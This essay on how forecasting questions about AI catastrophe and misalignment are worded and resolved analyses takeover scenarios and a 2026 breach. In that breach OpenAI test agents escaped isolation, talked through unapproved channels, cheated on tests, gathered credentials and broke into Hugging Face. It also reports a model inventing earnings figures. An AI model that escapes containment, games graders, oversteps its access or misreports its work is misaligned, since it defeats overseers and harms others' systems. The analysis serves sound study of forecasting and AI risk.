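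Some forecasters will also think only of misalignment when the question covers more. The phrase "artificial intelligence will cause" doesn't exclude people who use AI to kill. But one argument against an AI catastrophe in the XPT teams' written summaries was that AI systems won't have ill intent. That is relevant if the AI attacks of its own accord, but not if terrorists use it to attack.

Outcome questions also miss misalignment that does limited damage. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is about a breach of Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Someone who predicted this in 2022 would have earned no credit on a question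 about mass death.

Question writers can exclude some events they don't want to count without mentioning misalignment. Two Metaculus questions about disasters before 2032 require "an AI system behaving unexpectedly" and exclude disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Excluding disasters that a human ordered removes misuse, but excluding those that resulted from negligence could also remove many cases of misalignment. For the UN Scientific Panel on AI, the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A similar breach that killed thousands might therefore not count, even if the agents had pursued a goal that nobody gave them.

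### Defining existential catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on forecasts, with the concerned side at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, which ran in 2023, an existential catastrophe meant one of two things:

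- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity experiences "unrecoverable collapse": either global output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the human population stays below one million. Either condition has to begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economic condition requires a fall of about 99%. These numbers make the definition exact, but nobody could check the second part. An observer who found 900,000 people alive in 2101 would have to wait a million years to learn whether humanity recovers. The numbers are still useful because they give all forecasters the same outcome to consider.

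Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from an AI takeover. He saw no reason for a takeover to shrink the economy, and expected AI to expand it massively. He also expected whoever ended up in power to keep some humans around.

In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AI systems escape human control and kill billions of people as they take over, but leave a reasonable number alive. The AI systems or their successors control nearly all resources and give humans perhaps a billionth or a trillionth. Economic output stays high, and the population never falls below one million. In another scenario, AI systems negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and eventually acquire most power and resources through their labour, without slaughtering humans. Greenblatt counts both as existential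 catastrophes because of what humanity loses in the long run, though he accepts that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful one is.

If a forecaster shared Greenblatt's ratio and put the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI takeover at 40%, the correct answer under the institute's definition would be 10%. Readers might conclude that this forecaster was 90% confident humans would stay in charge. Greenblatt acknowledged that the project's concerned participants didn't seem to share his ratio, so the problem may have been smaller for them than it would have been for him.

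The institute's researchers replied that they had first wanted to stay closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They interviewed several experts but found no satisfactory resolution criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the relevant issues. The broader terms are hard to resolve because two resolvers could look at the same comfortable, AI-run world in 2100 and disagree about whether humanity had lost its potential, and no further observation would settle the disagreement.

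The researchers agreed with Greenblatt that a better question would have to define AI control of resources and power. He had suggested testing whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. His second condition was that either nobody intended these systems as successors, or somebody did but they are "importantly misaligned", for example because the group that appointed them would later think it much better to have kept control or to have had better-aligned systems.

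Without the second condition, a benevolent AI caretaker that people had deliberately chosen would count as a catastrophe. But the condition brings misalignment back into the question, along with the problem of whose wishes count. This wording uses the appointers' wishes, judged with hindsight. If a general handed a country to an AI system and remained delighted with it, that wouldn't count as a catastrophe, whatever the population thought. The resolver would also need to consult appointers who were still alive and whose opinions the AI systems hadn't shaped. Greenblatt himself thought it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

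His condition also fits poorly where nobody appoints the AI systems as a group and they don't seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen. AI systems replace people in work, decision-making, art and companionship because they are more competitive. Companies use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, so governments become less likely to resist. States funded mainly by taxes on AI profits need their citizens less. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI loses to competitors who do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

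The "appointers" in that scenario would be millions of managers, voters and customers, most of whom made only small decisions. A writer who wants to include the scenario would need indicators, such as the share of national income that people earn by working. But a low share wouldn't prove that people had lost their influence, because they might still vote and own the companies.

### The AI's place among the causes

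An outcome question also has to specify how AI must have contributed. Suppose an AI system helps a sect design a virus in 2037, and the sect releases it in 2040, killing a billion people. The table applies the wording of four exercises to this event.

| Exercise | AI's part | Size of the outcome | Forecast | Would the virus count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | "will cause" | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% (superforecasters) and 12% (AI experts) by 2100 | Yes, if a necessary contribution is enough |
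| Ragnarök series on Metaculus | "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" | Population falls by at least 10% within five years | 35%, given such a fall | Unclear, since the AI system did as it was told |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | "directly caused by AI", also "AI-related" | Over 10% of those living when a five-year period begins are dead when it ends | 5% by 2100 (experts) | Probably not under the first phrase, yes under the second |
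| AIRO, September 2026 | "AI was the proximate cause" | An event kills at least 10% of the population | 12.3% by 2100 (AI models) | Probably not, because people released the virus |

"Cause" is the loosest of these words. An AI system can cause a disaster by doing the damage itself or by supplying something that others needed. Another Metaculus question, with the same 5,000-survivor threshold as the XPT's extinction question, is more precise in its fine print. It covers events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the preceding year. If the sect couldn't have designed the virus alone, the AI's help would pass the "but for" test. The virus still wouldn't count, because the help came three years before the release.

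In the headline of *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI "failure-mode", but the criteria define this as a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of" AI systems. An autonomous weapon that destroys the cities it was built to destroy has been deployed but hasn't failed. A forecaster who reads only the headline would therefore exclude such weapons, which someone who reads the criteria would probably include.

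These readings also affect the answer to a follow-up question. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. In March 2025 the community's forecast was 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%. Forecasters who take "AI catastrophe" to mean a takeover may expect few survivors, while those who include wars and engineered diseases may expect many. Some of that range could therefore come from differences in what forecasters counted as an AI catastrophe, though we can't tell how much from the question page alone.

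"Proximate cause" is ambiguous. In everyday language it means the nearest cause in a chain, which in the case of the virus is its release by the sect. In law it means a cause close enough to the harm for a court to hold someone responsible. A deliberate act by somebody else often breaks the legal chain, so the release would probably be the proximate cause in law too. The two meanings can give different answers when no human acts deliberately between the AI's action and the harm. If an AI system shuts down a country's electricity and people die because hospital generators fail, the nearest cause is the generator failure, but the proximate cause in law might well be the shutdown.

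"AI-related" is the widest phrase, and forecasters disagree about how much it covers. In spring 2026, Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) included questions about the risk of a global catastrophe from any source and from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then calculated what share of the total risk each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about 67% under rapid AI progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Panellists who gave high shares saw AI as involved in every route to catastrophe, a premise that those who gave lower shares rejected.

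If a catastrophe counts as "AI-related" whenever AI is entangled in it, the term will soon stop distinguishing anything. By 2045, almost any nuclear war may involve AI somewhere in the chain of command. Two experts could agree on the chances of every war and pandemic but attribute very different shares to AI, because only one of them counts a war that would have happened anyway. But labels can't fully explain the effect of rapid AI progress. The median expert's forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% with rapid progress, compared with 10% when the question specified no scenario, and reclassifying wars as AI catastrophes wouldn't have raised that total.

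Forecasters sometimes notice the ambiguity themselves. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published its members' probabilities for possible precursors of existential risk, along with their comments. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. They gave a 70% chance of a million deaths due to AI if superintelligence arrives and 20% if it doesn't, or 40% overall. They gave the 70% figure "assuming AI-powered wars count". Another comment ends "not sure whether AI-caused wars count there". Samotsvety also gave probabilities for war, so anyone who adds up the risks may count the same deaths twice.

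The Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* deals with human involvement more explicitly. Harm from deepfakes or AI-generated libel doesn't count if humans merely used the AI as a tool, "like Photoshop". A campaign that humans started but an AI largely led does count, and anything in between resolves as N/A, which cancels the bets. The N/A rule reflects how hard mixed cases are to classify, but it changes what the price means, because traders are estimating the probability of a qualifying incident assuming the market isn't cancelled. If most serious incidents involve a mixture of human and AI decisions, forecasters will learn little about them from the market.

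Without the causal phrase, a question also covers extinction that AI didn't cause. After the XPT, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, and then to give "the probability of human extinction" by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Without that assumption, the same group had given 0.225% to extinction caused by AI. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecasts if AGI arrives. But the new question, taken literally, covers extinction from any cause, and the median superforecaster in the main tournament had already put that at 1% by 2100. A superforecaster could therefore have given both answers while believing that AGI made no difference. The respondents may well have assumed that the question was about AI, but its wording didn't require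 them to.

### How much harm

In the same wave of LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The same panel's median for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity over the same period was 2%. A newspaper could use either figure to report what experts think of the danger from AI. The main difference is the size of the event, since a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50.

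Panellists probably also had different causes in mind for the two questions. They most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Few of these require a misaligned system, so the 62% is mostly a forecast of accidents and attacks, and someone who thinks misalignment is impossible could give the same answer.

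A threshold that combines deaths with money also implies an exchange rate between them, which its writers may not have intended. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered in several rounds. Its threshold for a catastrophic outcome was a million deaths or $100 billion. The dollar amount is the same as in LEAP's question, but the number of deaths is 20,000 times as high.

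| Question | Deaths | Damage | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Manifold incident market | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| One of AIRO's incident thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

LEAP's thresholds work out to $2 billion per death, so its event is far easier to reach through deaths than through economic damage. A single accident with a self-driving coach could kill 50 people, while $100 billion is the cost of a major hurricane. In the Delphi study, economic damage will usually be the easier route. Noetel reports that the study's experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level within five years. LEAP's experts gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance. Both results concern "catastrophe", but one year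 of very costly fraud could be enough to reach the Delphi study's catastrophic level.

The question writer also has to specify which losses count. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion, although the AI had harmed nobody. The rules of *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* exclude temporary market crashes and falls in a company's share price caused by reputational damage. Without such a rule, a question about disasters could resolve Yes because investors reacted to a successful new model.

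A question can count a single event or add up harm over time. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes an expert panellist who called one such question "severely flawed". The panellist argued that if 200 graphic designers who had earned $50,000 each lose a year's work to generative AI, the damage exceeds $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion. LEAP's wording avoids this problem by requiring an event, though forecasters may disagree about whether a year of cyberattacks by the same group is one event or many.

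Even "a tenth of humanity" can be measured in different ways. Suppose a slow catastrophe kills 600 million people over five years, out of a population of 8.2 billion. In that time, about 300 million other people would die anyway and about 650 million would be born. LEAP's question, as the institute summarises it, is whether more than 10% of the people alive at the start die by the end. Read literally, it would resolve yes, because all 900 million deaths count, and they are 11% of the population. AIRO's threshold counts only people the event kills, and 600 million is 7%. The Ragnarök series measures the fall in population, which is only 3% once births are included.

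Comparisons between studies often combine several of these differences. Hadshar sets the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 beside Carlsmith's figure of about 14% by 2070. That figure is the probability that his first four premises all hold:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

The fourth premise requires misaligned power-seeking that does, for example, more than $1 trillion of damage, possibly without killing anyone. The XPT question requires hundreds of millions of deaths but doesn't require misalignment. Hadshar also lists Ord's 10% for an AI existential catastrophe by 2120 next to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, noting that Ord's definition is strictly broader. The footnotes explain these differences, but people who copy the numbers may omit the footnotes.

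### Two forecasts from one institute

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. The dashboard's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), describes how each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The forecasts update weekly. At launch in September 2026, the dashboard's combined forecast, the median of four models, was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The institute compared this with the LEAP experts' 2% on what it called "a similar question".

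The two questions are similar but not identical. AIRO's question requires AI to be the "proximate cause" of the catastrophe, while the institute's summary of LEAP uses both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related". Elsewhere, the announcement calls AIRO's 6% the probability of an "AI-related catastrophe". A reader who sees only that phrase would include the sect's virus, even though the models' forecasts may exclude it. The two questions may also treat ordinary deaths differently, as in the example of the slow catastrophe.

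The forecasters and the dates differ too. LEAP's experts answered between 19 May and 10 June, and the models answered on 10 September, after the Hugging Face breach and several more months of AI progress. Even on the same AIRO question, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, a fivefold difference. The threefold gap between AIRO and LEAP could therefore have arisen without any difference in wording.

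Forecasts of a catastrophe from any cause give a rough indication of how much the causal wording matters. Whether a pandemic counts as an AI catastrophe affects the AI forecast but not the total. If the models and the experts differed only in what they attributed to AI, their totals would agree. The models' total by 2050 was 8.5%, but the experts' was 4.2%. This gap of 4.3 percentage points is about the same as the 4-point gap in their AI forecasts. Subtracting medians is imprecise, and the wording of the total may also have differed, but these figures suggest that the models expected more catastrophes than the experts, and didn't just attribute more of them to AI. The institute could easily test this by giving the models LEAP's exact text.

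Another comparison in the announcement has a larger mismatch. To show how much forecasts vary, the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the experts' 2% with an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of a 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades. Extinction is a much narrower outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity. If Amodei meant extinction, the disagreement is even greater than the gap between the two numbers, but it could be much smaller if he meant "doom" in a looser sense.

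AIRO's outcomes also include "misalignment incidents" and "AI-enabled human disempowerment", but the announcement defines neither. It does specify that forecasts for incidents concern cumulative harm, and that each threshold can be reached through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. The size of the harm is therefore clearer than what makes it misalignment. For example, if an agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes a hospital's records, the resulting deaths count towards the total only if such mistakes are misalignment.

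"AI-enabled human disempowerment" does not specify who ends up with power. It could be AI systems that seized it, as in Greenblatt's violent scenario, or nobody in particular, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. It could also be a small group of people who use obedient AI systems to rule everyone else. Only the first case clearly involves misaligned AI, so anyone quoting AIRO's forecast as a measure of misalignment should first check the exact question the models answered.

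## Testing the criteria on cases before launch

A writer can find many of these gaps before publishing a question by trying its criteria on specific events, some invented and some real.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question has a definite answer. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including what each AI system computes and what each engineer thinks. The question passes if the clairvoyant could resolve it without asking the writer what they meant.

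"Will a misaligned AI system cause a disaster by 2035?" fails the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant might foresee that a hospital's scheduling agent will postpone 400 difficult operations to improve the hospital's waiting-time figures and that nine patients will die, but would still need to know whose intentions determine whether the agent is misaligned, whether nine deaths make a disaster, and whether postponing an operation causes a death. "Will an AI agent delete a file before 2028 that its user had told it in writing to keep?" does much better, though the clairvoyant may wonder whether moving a file to the recycle bin counts as deleting it.

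Real resolvers know far less than a clairvoyant. "Will any AI system hide a long-term goal from its developers before 2030?" could pass the test, given a good definition of a goal, because the clairvoyant can look inside every system. But a human resolver would find no evidence if the system hid its goal well. It therefore helps to repeat the test, replacing the clairvoyant with an ordinary person who has read every public document up to the resolution date. If only the clairvoyant could answer, the question needs an observable criterion, such as a finding by a named evaluator.

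Neither version of the test would have caught the fault in the North Korean missile market, whose criteria were clear but led to the wrong resolution. To catch that kind of fault, a question writer has to compare how cases resolve under the criteria with how they were meant to resolve.

### Writing and resolving test cases

A test case is a short description of a real or invented event that somebody classifies as counting or not counting. A simple procedure has four steps:

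1. The writer describes ten or twelve events, about half of which should count. Most should be close calls, and some should come in pairs that differ in a single fact. The writer records the intended answers and keeps them private.
2. At least three people who didn't help write the question resolve every case alone, using only the criteria. They answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and mark the phrase that decided it.
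3. The writer compares their answers with one another and with the intended answers, then rewrites the phrases that caused trouble.
4. New people resolve the old cases and some fresh ones, in case the new wording works only for the events that prompted it.

Suppose Farah wants to learn about agents with aims of their own. She drafts the question "Will an AI agent act against its deployer's instructions and cause at least $1 million of damage in 2027?" and tests it on three cases involving a hospital's AI agent. In the first, the hospital sets a spending limit of $10,000, and the agent knowingly orders $3 million of ventilators to collect a supplier's loyalty points. In the second, the agent places the same order under the same limit, but because it misreads a decimal point. In the third, the hospital's only instruction is to save money, and the agent cancels the fire insurance a week before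 a $5 million fire.

Five colleagues resolve the cases. They all count the loyalty-points case, as Farah intended. They also all count the decimal-point case, because the agent exceeded its limit. Farah wanted to exclude honest mistakes, so the criteria are clear here but cover the wrong events. Gil calls a question with this fault "misaligned", which is apt but confusing when the question is about misaligned AI. The colleagues split three to two on the insurance case, because cancelling the policy did save money at first. The criteria are therefore ambiguous, and Farah has to choose a meaning. If she had only asked her colleagues whether the question was clear, they might well have said yes.

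With more cases, it is useful to calculate how often two resolvers agree. If *y* out of *n* resolvers answer yes and the rest answer no, the share of pairs who agree is:

agreement = [*y*(*y* − 1) + (*n* − *y*)(*n* − *y* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For the insurance case this gives (6 + 2) / 20, or 40%. An average over all the cases can hide a score this low. If eight cases out of ten are unanimous and two split three to two, average agreement is 88%, which looks reassuring even if one of the two disputed events is the most likely to happen.

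No writer can remove every ambiguity, and Gil points out that an ambiguity affects forecasts less when the disputed event is less likely. Farah might think there is a 4% chance of an event that clearly counts, and a further 6% chance that only a disputed event like the insurance case occurs. Forecasters who agree with her on these probabilities could then answer anything from 4% to 10%, so she should fix the wording. If the disputed event had a 0.1% chance, she could leave the wording as it is.

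Outsiders and language models can help find test cases. Gil reported in 2021 that the prediction exchange Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in its criteria. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, likes the idea of having language models write pages of edge cases, since people would find the work tedious. But if people will resolve the question, people should resolve the test cases too. Several models might interpret a phrase the same way, so testing only with models could miss an ambiguity that people would disagree about.

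Criteria are much easier to fix before launch. Changing them later can be unfair to forecasters who relied on the old ones, as Gil notes, and publishing a corrected question beside the original divides forecasters' attention. The writer can also reuse the cases after launch to find out how forecasters interpret the question.

### Four faults to look for

Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* describes several ways technical questions miss the uncertainty their writers care about. Four are especially likely in questions about misalignment.

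Ambiguity is the easiest flaw to find, because resolvers disagree about the same test case. "Will a leading AI model resist shutdown in 2027?" might cover a model that disables the shutdown command, one that asks for time to finish its task, or one that misses the command while working on a task.

Criteria can also omit a situation. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question about whether a journal article will find speech-recognition software better than human listeners. Its criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better in some fields and worse in most. A question that resolves yes "if an independent evaluator finds that a released model hides its goals" has a similar gap, because two evaluators may disagree, or the finding may concern a version the developer has already withdrawn. The writer could name three evaluators, require two to agree, and count any version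 the public was able to use.

Some questions have a trivial route to yes, meaning that the answer depends mostly on something uninteresting. Parallel Forecast mentions a question about when a program would play the game Angry Birds better than any human. The answer turned out to depend more on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try than on how hard the game was. "Will OpenAI report more than ten cases of misalignment in 2027?" has the same weakness, because the answer depends more on the company's disclosure policy than on its models. The company could report more cases even as its models' behaviour improved.

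In a spurious resolution, an event satisfies the criteria but has little to do with their purpose. Parallel Forecast adapts a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea, which several countries claim, would cost lives. A warship that accidentally ran over a fishing boat would have resolved it yes. A writer thinking of a national emergency might ask whether a public authority will shut down an AI system for disobeying instructions before 2030. That question would resolve yes if a town council switched off a library chatbot for recommending the wrong branch.

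Gil explains that such a fault harms either the question writer or the forecasters. Forecasters who notice it will estimate the chance that a library chatbot meets the criteria, so the writer learns nothing about emergencies. If they don't notice it, the writer gets useful forecasts, but the forecasters lose points or money when the chatbot resolves the question. A surprisingly high probability can therefore be a sign that forecasters have noticed a way for the question to resolve yes that the writer missed.

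### Who resolves the question

The choice of resolver, who applies the criteria, matters most when people agree on what happened but disagree about what caused it.

The question's author knows what it was meant to cover and can follow that intent. In a dispute over the cause, though, the author will tend to accept the explanation that fits their own views on AI, so forecasters have to predict those views. An exchange's employee may have less of a stake. Kalshi has a staff member judge whether events meet the criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten, but staff can follow the wording too literally. When Kalshi ran a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, The New York Times published a preliminary figure within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first figure. Relying on the first report would be risky for AI incidents, because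 the earliest reports often leave out the cause.

Polymarket often resolves questions by "a consensus of credible reporting". This works well for facts that journalists can check, but less well for labels. Its traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Most media organisations at first avoided calling a jacket he wore a suit, then some started to, and the resolution changed several times before ending at no. News reports would be just as unreliable for deciding whether an AI "went rogue". After the breach of Hugging Face, many headlines used the word "rogue", but Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent was "running amok".

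When a Polymarket resolution is disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency vote on it, and those who vote with the minority lose some of their holdings to the majority. Voters therefore try to vote with the majority. That usually leads them to the right answer, but if the cause of an event is unclear, they may converge on the most popular explanation. They also sometimes have to judge intent. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory, and resolved its invasion market to no. A resolver who has to infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour faces the same difficulty, with fewer public statements to go on.

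An incident database classifies every event by the same scheme. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) is an entry in such a database, labelled "AI Incident", with an AI-generated explanation of the label. The label depends on the harm done, whatever caused the breach, so the database suits a question about harm involving AI but not one about misalignment. The entry also combines incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, so a question that counted entries would count three companies' incidents as one.

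Any single source can also be wrong on the day a question resolves. Another Polymarket question depended on a research institute's maps of the war in Ukraine. Hours before it resolved, the maps showed Russia in control of a town it hadn't taken. The question resolved yes, and the institute later called the change "unapproved".

For disputed causes, the best choice is usually an expert panel or resolution council, a group that the writer appoints before launch to vote on hard cases. Its members can examine technical evidence and explain their decision, but they can't settle a dispute that divides their own field. A council of three alignment researchers and two security specialists might classify a breach differently from one with those numbers reversed. The writer can limit this effect by having members vote separately on simpler matters, such as whether the system exceeded its permissions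 and whether it was pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, and then applying the criteria to the results. The rules should also state how strong the evidence must be and what happens if there isn't enough.

A council can't count on an outside investigation to answer its questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out that METR's planned review of the Hugging Face breach would briefly address specific questions and would not fully analyze the causes.

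### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work without internet access. They got past the isolation, exchanged information through an unapproved channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

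The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, though this did not improve their scores. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group, while others decided that the attack was unethical and left. Many already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

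Commentators largely accept this account but classify the breach differently. The United Nations Scientific Panel on AI found a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel is most concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats the breach mainly as an alignment failure, when the failure lay in corporate oversight and the test environment. They worry that this presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and draws attention away from the company's liability.

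Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position in between. They call such incidents "primarily a security story" and think that known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the breach. But they also see an alignment failure, and they don't think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem. They disagree with many safety researchers partly about remedies, since they expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment.

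These views are compatible with the same account of the breach, in which it required both a test environment that allowed an attack and agents willing to carry one out. If a question counts any necessary cause, misalignment and poor security would both qualify. If it requires misalignment to be the main cause, the resolver would have to choose between them, and the choice may depend on which one the resolver thinks OpenAI should have fixed.

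Commentators also disagreed about the word "rogue". Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, stressed that the AI hadn't turned on anyone and was trying to achieve its defined objective. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word because the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, mostly accepted Buckley's facts but thought the conclusion misleading. The "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world because it was told to make paperclips, wouldn't be rogue by Buckley's standard either. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, similarly argued that an AI can do what it was told and still be misaligned.

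Alexander also reports that Samuel Hammond, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes an AI system that merely misbehaves, as these agents did, from a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) instead calls the breach an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue". It also notes that the models' weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut the models down. Because the weights stayed there, the breach falls outside Hammond's definition but not the foundation's. A question about an AI "escaping" should therefore specify whether the weights have to leave the developer's computers or whether the system only has to act beyond them.

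### OpenAI's reporting framework

In its own account, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and identifies four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting on seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. Three weeks later, OpenAI published its framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment.

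Journalists described the misalignment covered by OpenAI's framework in different ways. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes it as goals or actions that diverge from human intentions and values. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes it as a failure to follow human values and safety goals. If a researcher asked a model to break a safety rule and it obeyed, the model would have failed to follow a safety goal but done what the researcher intended. A question that relies on OpenAI's definition should quote OpenAI's text.

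Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the company's safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

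This procedure covers much smaller events than the Hugging Face breach. In one of the first six reports, a model invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. A question that resolves yes on any misalignment report from OpenAI would count both, and it might also favour small incidents over large ones. If invented figures and a breach of another company were both discovered in early December, OpenAI would probably report the figures before the end of the year but might not report the breach by then.

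A question's dates can also be ambiguous. OpenAI said it had observed the six behaviours in the preceding six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before the announcement. OpenAI may have noticed some incidents long after they happened. A question about incidents "in 2026" should therefore specify whether the behaviour, its discovery or its publication must fall in that year.

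Legal definitions are narrower than OpenAI's. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that no AI breakout up to the end of November clearly qualified as a "critical safety incident" under California's law. They add that the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach, since it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The OECD's entry, by contrast, lists harm to property and fundamental rights.

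### Five wordings applied to the breach

The table applies five wordings from the two preceding sections to the facts public by the end of August 2026. The Metaculus disaster questions also require a large number of deaths, but the table leaves out that requirement to test their causal wording.

| Wording | Does the breach count? | Phrase that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' title about an AI that gains unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment | Yes | "outside its designated environment" |
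| Carlsmith's misaligned power-seeking | Depends | because of problems with its objectives |
| A prohibited action that the system continues or conceals after an authorised person tried to stop it | Depends | tried to stop it |
| Manifold's loss-of-control incident | No | directly causes more than $100 million in damages |
| Metaculus' disasters from an AI system behaving unexpectedly, excluding human negligence | Depends | human negligence |

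The Manifold question comes out as no even though the agents operated in ways their developer didn't intend and evaded oversight. Kapoor and Narayanan call the harm from these incidents relatively small, and OpenAI's account gives no dollar figure. OpenAI held back its largest training run afterwards and mentions "significant cost and delays". Even if those delays cost more than $100 million, the word "directly" would probably exclude them because they resulted from the company's response.

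On Carlsmith's definition, the agents actively tried to gain access that OpenAI hadn't intended them to have. A resolver who agrees with Mogull could say that the agents were pursuing the objective OpenAI gave them and that the fault lay elsewhere. But OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat in its tests. That favours a yes, because it suggests that the model had learned to pursue high scores in ways its designers didn't want.

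This case reveals a flaw in the wording about a prohibited action, which the section on misalignment and agency proposed. In early July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. Agents then found another way to reach the internet. The team had taken away their access, but its leaders didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, so it is unclear whether anyone "tried to stop" them. A better version would require that the system regained access that its developer or deployer had removed, whether or not they knew what the system was doing. It should also treat different copies of one model as the same system, since the agents that regained access may not have been the ones that lost it.

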